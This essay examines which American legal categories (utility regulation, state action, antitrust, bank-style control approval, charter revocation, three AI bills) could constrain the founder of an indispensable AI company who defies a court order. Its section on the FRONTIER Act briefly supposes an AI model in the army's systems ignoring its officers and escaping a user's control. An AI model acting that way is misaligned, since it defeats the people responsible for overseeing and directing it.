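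The political theorist David Ciepley argues in "Beyond Public and Private" (2013) that governments in effect franchise corporations. Investors could not create a corporation's main features by agreeing among themselves. For example, a patient injured by a hospital's AI system never agreed that the developer's shareholders would owe nothing beyond what they paid for their shares. The board's authority over the company's property also comes from the charter, since the shareholders do not own that property. Ciepley concludes that corporations are neither purely private nor purely public, and that a state may expect something in return for what it grants.

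Contractarians, who see a company as a web of private agreements, reply that incorporation stopped being a favour in the nineteenth century. An official now has to register any company whose papers are in order. Robert Hessen argued in *In Defense of the Corporation* (1979) that lenders and suppliers could agree by contract to claim only against the company's assets, so the law merely saves them from having to write those contracts.

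Ciepley's argument is the stronger one where it concerns people who have no contract with the company. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, who are sympathetic to the economic view of the firm, concluded in 2000 that contracts alone could not realistically protect a company's assets from its shareholders' personal creditors. A company with a million shareholders would need a waiver from every creditor of each one. Ciepley's theory gives a state a reason to attach conditions to a charter, but it doesn't show which conditions are fair. States also regulate partnerships, which need no charter, so most of the categories below would apply whichever side was right. The dispute matters more for compensation, because shareholders have a weaker claim to it if a new duty is a condition of a public grant than if it rewrites a private bargain.

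### A founder who refuses a court order

Suppose a listed AI company is worth $1 trillion, and banks, hospitals and the army cannot replace its systems. The founder owns ten of its 100 shares. Those ten carry ten votes each and the others carry one, so the founder has 52.6% of the votes. After a dispute over contracts, the founder decides to cut off the army and some of the hospitals. A federal court orders the company to keep serving them until the case ends, and the founder refuses.

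The judge can already punish this as contempt, and each legal category would add different powers.

### Utilities and common carriers

A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, must serve all customers on reasonable terms. A public utility, such as an electricity company, usually has a similar duty, and a commission also sets its prices.

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a limit on the prices that Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. Nine firms controlled all fourteen warehouses and agreed on their prices each year, so farmers and merchants had little choice but to pay. The Court held that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control. Since *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about the price of milk, a legislature has not had to show that a business belongs to a special class before regulating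 it. Congress could therefore pass a law regulating an AI company as a utility.

A commission could then require the founder to get its permission before cutting off the hospitals, as telephone companies generally must before they stop serving a community.

Price regulation could cost shareholders a great deal, though the founder would keep all the votes. If investors had put $200 billion into the company and it earned $60 billion a year, a 9% cap on the return on that investment would cut profit to $18 billion. If investors also required 9%, the company would be worth only about $200 billion, and a 1% stake would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. Shareholders would probably have no claim for the difference. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a 6.5% return on about half the value that a gas company had claimed for its property.

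A duty to serve everyone also fits AI badly, because a lab must be able to refuse customers who want to build a weapon. A law could make exceptions for safety, but the founder might use them to refuse the army by calling it an unsafe customer. A lab that still had to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips would also have trouble raising the money if it could offer investors only an electricity company's rate of return.

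### Companies that count as the state

The American Constitution mostly restrains governments, but courts sometimes apply it to a private party that they treat as a "state actor". A shipbuilding company owned the whole town of Chickasaw, Alabama. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on a sidewalk there against the company's wishes, and Alabama convicted her of trespass. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because people in a company town have the same freedom of speech and religion as people anywhere else.

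Later judges read *Marsh* narrowly. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), two producers said that a nonprofit running New York's public access television channels had punished them for a film that criticised it. The Court ruled against them 5–4. It held that performing a public function makes a private body a state actor only if governments have traditionally and exclusively performed that function, and that running television channels does not qualify.

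*Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) is closer to the AI example. A woman in Pennsylvania complained that her electricity company had cut her off without a hearing. The Court held that the company was not a state actor, even though it was heavily regulated by the state and had a partial monopoly. By this reasoning, hospitals' dependence on an AI company would not make the company a state actor, but its work for the army might make it one. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court treated a private doctor as a state actor because a prison had hired him to provide care that the state owed its inmates.

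Even if the company were a state actor, the founder might not have to obey the army. The people harmed would have to sue and show that the company had violated their constitutional rights. Courts have generally held that the Constitution limits what governments do to people but does not oblige governments to provide services. The state-action doctrine would help more if the company punished hospitals for criticising the founder. Shareholders would pay any damages through the company, and their voting power would not change.

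### Breaking the company up

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States, but the Sherman Act of 1890 applies if a company gains or keeps one by improperly excluding rivals, for instance by forbidding its customers to use rivals' models. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the states and injured competitors can all sue. A successful suit could give hospitals another supplier, so one founder's refusal to supply them would matter less.

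Shareholders normally keep their investment when a company is broken up. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil of New Jersey to give up 33 subsidiaries, and its shareholders received shares in each one in proportion to their holdings. John D. Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the parent, became much richer as the companies' shares rose.

The same method would give the AI founder 52.6% of the votes in every new company. To end the founder's control, a court would also have to order the sale of some companies to other owners or cancel the founder's extra votes. It would have to divide the technology too. Model weights are easy to copy, so several successors could each receive a full set, but storing them in more places would create more opportunities for theft.

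Antitrust cases are slow. The government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up only in 1984. Judges have also become wary of ordering breakups. In 2001 an appeals court reversed an order to split Microsoft. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google.

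### Approval of who may control the company

Banking law is the only one of these categories that directly concerns the controller. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone who wants control of a bank must notify its federal regulator, who normally has 60 days to object and can consider the buyer's competence, experience, integrity and finances. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 covers any company that holds 25% of a class of a bank's voting shares, controls the election of most of its directors, or has a "controlling influence" over it. If Congress applied those tests to AI companies, they would probably cover both the founders' company and the trust at Anthropic, since each holds all of a special class of voting shares.

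Requiring approval to buy control would not stop a founder who already had it. Bank regulators can also remove a controlling shareholder who has broken the law, if the conduct caused certain kinds of harm or gain and involved dishonesty or wilful disregard for the bank's safety. They can then bar that person from voting for directors at any bank.

In the example, this would take away the founder's 100 votes but not the founder's shares. The other 90 votes would decide the election, so one ordinary share would carry 1.1% of the votes instead of 0.53%. The share price might rise if investors had feared the founder, or fall if they thought nobody else could run the company.

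Bank regulators can also limit a company's growth. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets in 2018 after the bank opened millions of accounts customers had not asked for. It did not lift the cap until 2025.

An AI regulator with these powers would protect minority shareholders better than a utility commission would, but it could misuse the powers. A president could try to keep critics from running AI companies, and a standard like "integrity" is vague enough to make that easier. Regulators would also judge controllers by the danger they pose to the public, so a founder who ran a safe company but never paid a dividend would probably pass.

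### Limits on purpose and the loss of a charter

Early American charters often limited a corporation to one purpose, such as running a canal, and a state could sue if the company did anything else. Modern charters usually allow any lawful business, and outsiders cannot enforce a public benefit corporation's stated purpose. States can still sue to revoke a charter. In Delaware, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke one if the company abuses its powers. A corporation that repeatedly defied court orders would be a plausible target for such a suit.

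In 1890, Ohio sued to revoke the charter of Standard Oil of Ohio, whose shareholders had handed nearly all their shares to nine trustees in New York. The trustees controlled dozens of companies and chose their directors. In *State ex rel. Watson v. Standard Oil Co.* (1892), the Ohio Supreme Court held that the company had no power to let the trustees run it and that the arrangement aimed at a monopoly. The court ordered the company to leave the trust but did not revoke its charter, because the state had waited too long to ask for that.

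The trust took years to wind up, and in 1899 most of the business came together again under Standard Oil of New Jersey, a holding company that New Jersey's looser law allowed. New York's courts had gone further in 1890 by dissolving a sugar refiner that had joined a similar trust, but that trust also reorganised in New Jersey.

Revocation would end all shareholders' votes, including the founder's. The company's assets would go first to its creditors and then to shareholders, in equal amounts per share. In a forced sale, shareholders could get much less than $1 trillion. The hospitals would lose their service unless a buyer kept the systems running, and that buyer might be the founder. Modern judges are reluctant to dissolve even unpopular corporations. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state seek the dissolution of the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group whose leaders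 the state accused of misusing the group's money.

| Category | Trigger and enforcer | What it would stop | Effect on shareholders | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility or common carrier | A statute; a commission | Cutting off customers, overcharging | Profit may fall sharply; votes unchanged | Labs must refuse dangerous customers |
| State actor | A traditional, exclusive government function, or close work with the state; people harmed, in court | Violations of constitutional rights | Company pays damages; votes unchanged | Dependence is not enough, and there is usually no duty to serve |
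| Antitrust | Exclusion of rivals; governments and competitors | One company's hold on a market | Shares in each successor; founder may control all of them | Takes years |
| Bank-style control rules | Gaining control, or serious misconduct; a regulator | An unfit person's control | Shares kept; founder's votes may go | No such law covers AI, and officials could favour allies |
| Charter revocation | Abuse of corporate powers; a state attorney general | The corporation's existence | Paid after creditors; all votes end | Service may stop, or the business may reorganise elsewhere |

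### The three bills before Congress

Congress has so far focused on AI models rather than the owners of AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests models | Main power | Approval of owners or controllers |
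|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | None |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release | None described |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, limits on growth and wider liability | None described |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. The July text applied its strictest duties to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* put the number of such developers at roughly five.

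The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), came nearest to dealing with ownership. It would have required large developers to register and name their owners, but the regulator could not have rejected an owner. A private company would have had to name everyone with at least a 5% interest, but a listed one only those with at least 50%. OpenAI would therefore have had to name its Foundation and Microsoft. SpaceX might not have had to name Elon Musk, who has about 82% of the votes but less than half the equity, unless "interest" included votes. This gap would have hidden little, because securities law already makes large holders of listed companies disclose their stakes.

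The same text would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). No other federal official could have restricted a model on those grounds. That restriction and the developer's right to a hearing and an appeal would have given shareholders some predictability.

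These orders would not have helped much against the founder in the example. The bill counted a risk as catastrophic only if a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make a weapon, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or a user. A founder who switches off a hospital's system has done none of these things. If the AI inside the army's computers ignored its officers, it might count as escaping a user's control, but the Secretary could only suspend or restrict the model, which would also leave the army without the service. The bill also excluded a fall in share value from property damage, so investors' losses could not trigger an order.

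Breaking an emergency order could cost a company up to $10 million a day for each violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so one violation would cost at most about 8% of that. The criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably matter more to a founder with only a tenth of the shares. The orders would also bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helped to evade them, so the founder could not avoid an order by moving the model to another of their companies.

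Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say the Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. That practice rests on a framework that the administration had not published by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). With a statute, investors would at least know what their company needed permission for.

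Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would intervene most in how a company is run. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could make developers set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers could stop a founder from using AI to build an insurmountable lead in secret. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cost shareholders money.

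The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, which could be too late if a lab's lead grew as quickly as some researchers expect.

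A 2025 Senate bill would have the government study ways to manage artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki. Apart from that bill and Senator Sanders's plan for a public stake, Congress has shown little interest in who owns or controls the labs.

### Whether anyone could carry out the order

As of December 2026, the main gap in these legal categories is that no regulator has to approve the person who controls an AI company, although American courts can compel such companies and customers can usually switch to another lab. Someone who would fail the test for owning a small bank could lawfully buy control of an AI developer, subject to merger and national security reviews, which use different criteria. Congress could close this gap by adapting the banking rules.

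If a company became irreplaceable, the law would fall short in enforcement. The founder in the example has already ignored one court order, and a utility commission or an AI regulator would mostly issue more orders. Bank regulators succeed because they can take over a bank and keep it running. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, 10 March 2023. By Monday the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had replaced the chief executive and reopened the bank, and about two weeks later it sold most of the business to a competitor. Depositors kept their money, while the parent company went bankrupt and its shares became almost worthless.

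The Corporation could do this because it had staff who understood banks, legal control of the assets and other banks to sell to. No American agency could run a leading AI lab on a weekend's notice. An agency would need the weights, enough chips, engineers willing to work for it, and models that followed its instructions over the founder's. A government could prepare by requiring the lab to keep a working copy of its models with an independent operator, and requiring hospitals and the army to maintain a second supplier.

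These preparations would make shareholders' stock worth less, because a company cannot charge as much when its customers can replace it. But a court could then enforce an order against the founder, including an order to pay a dividend, without shutting down a hospital.
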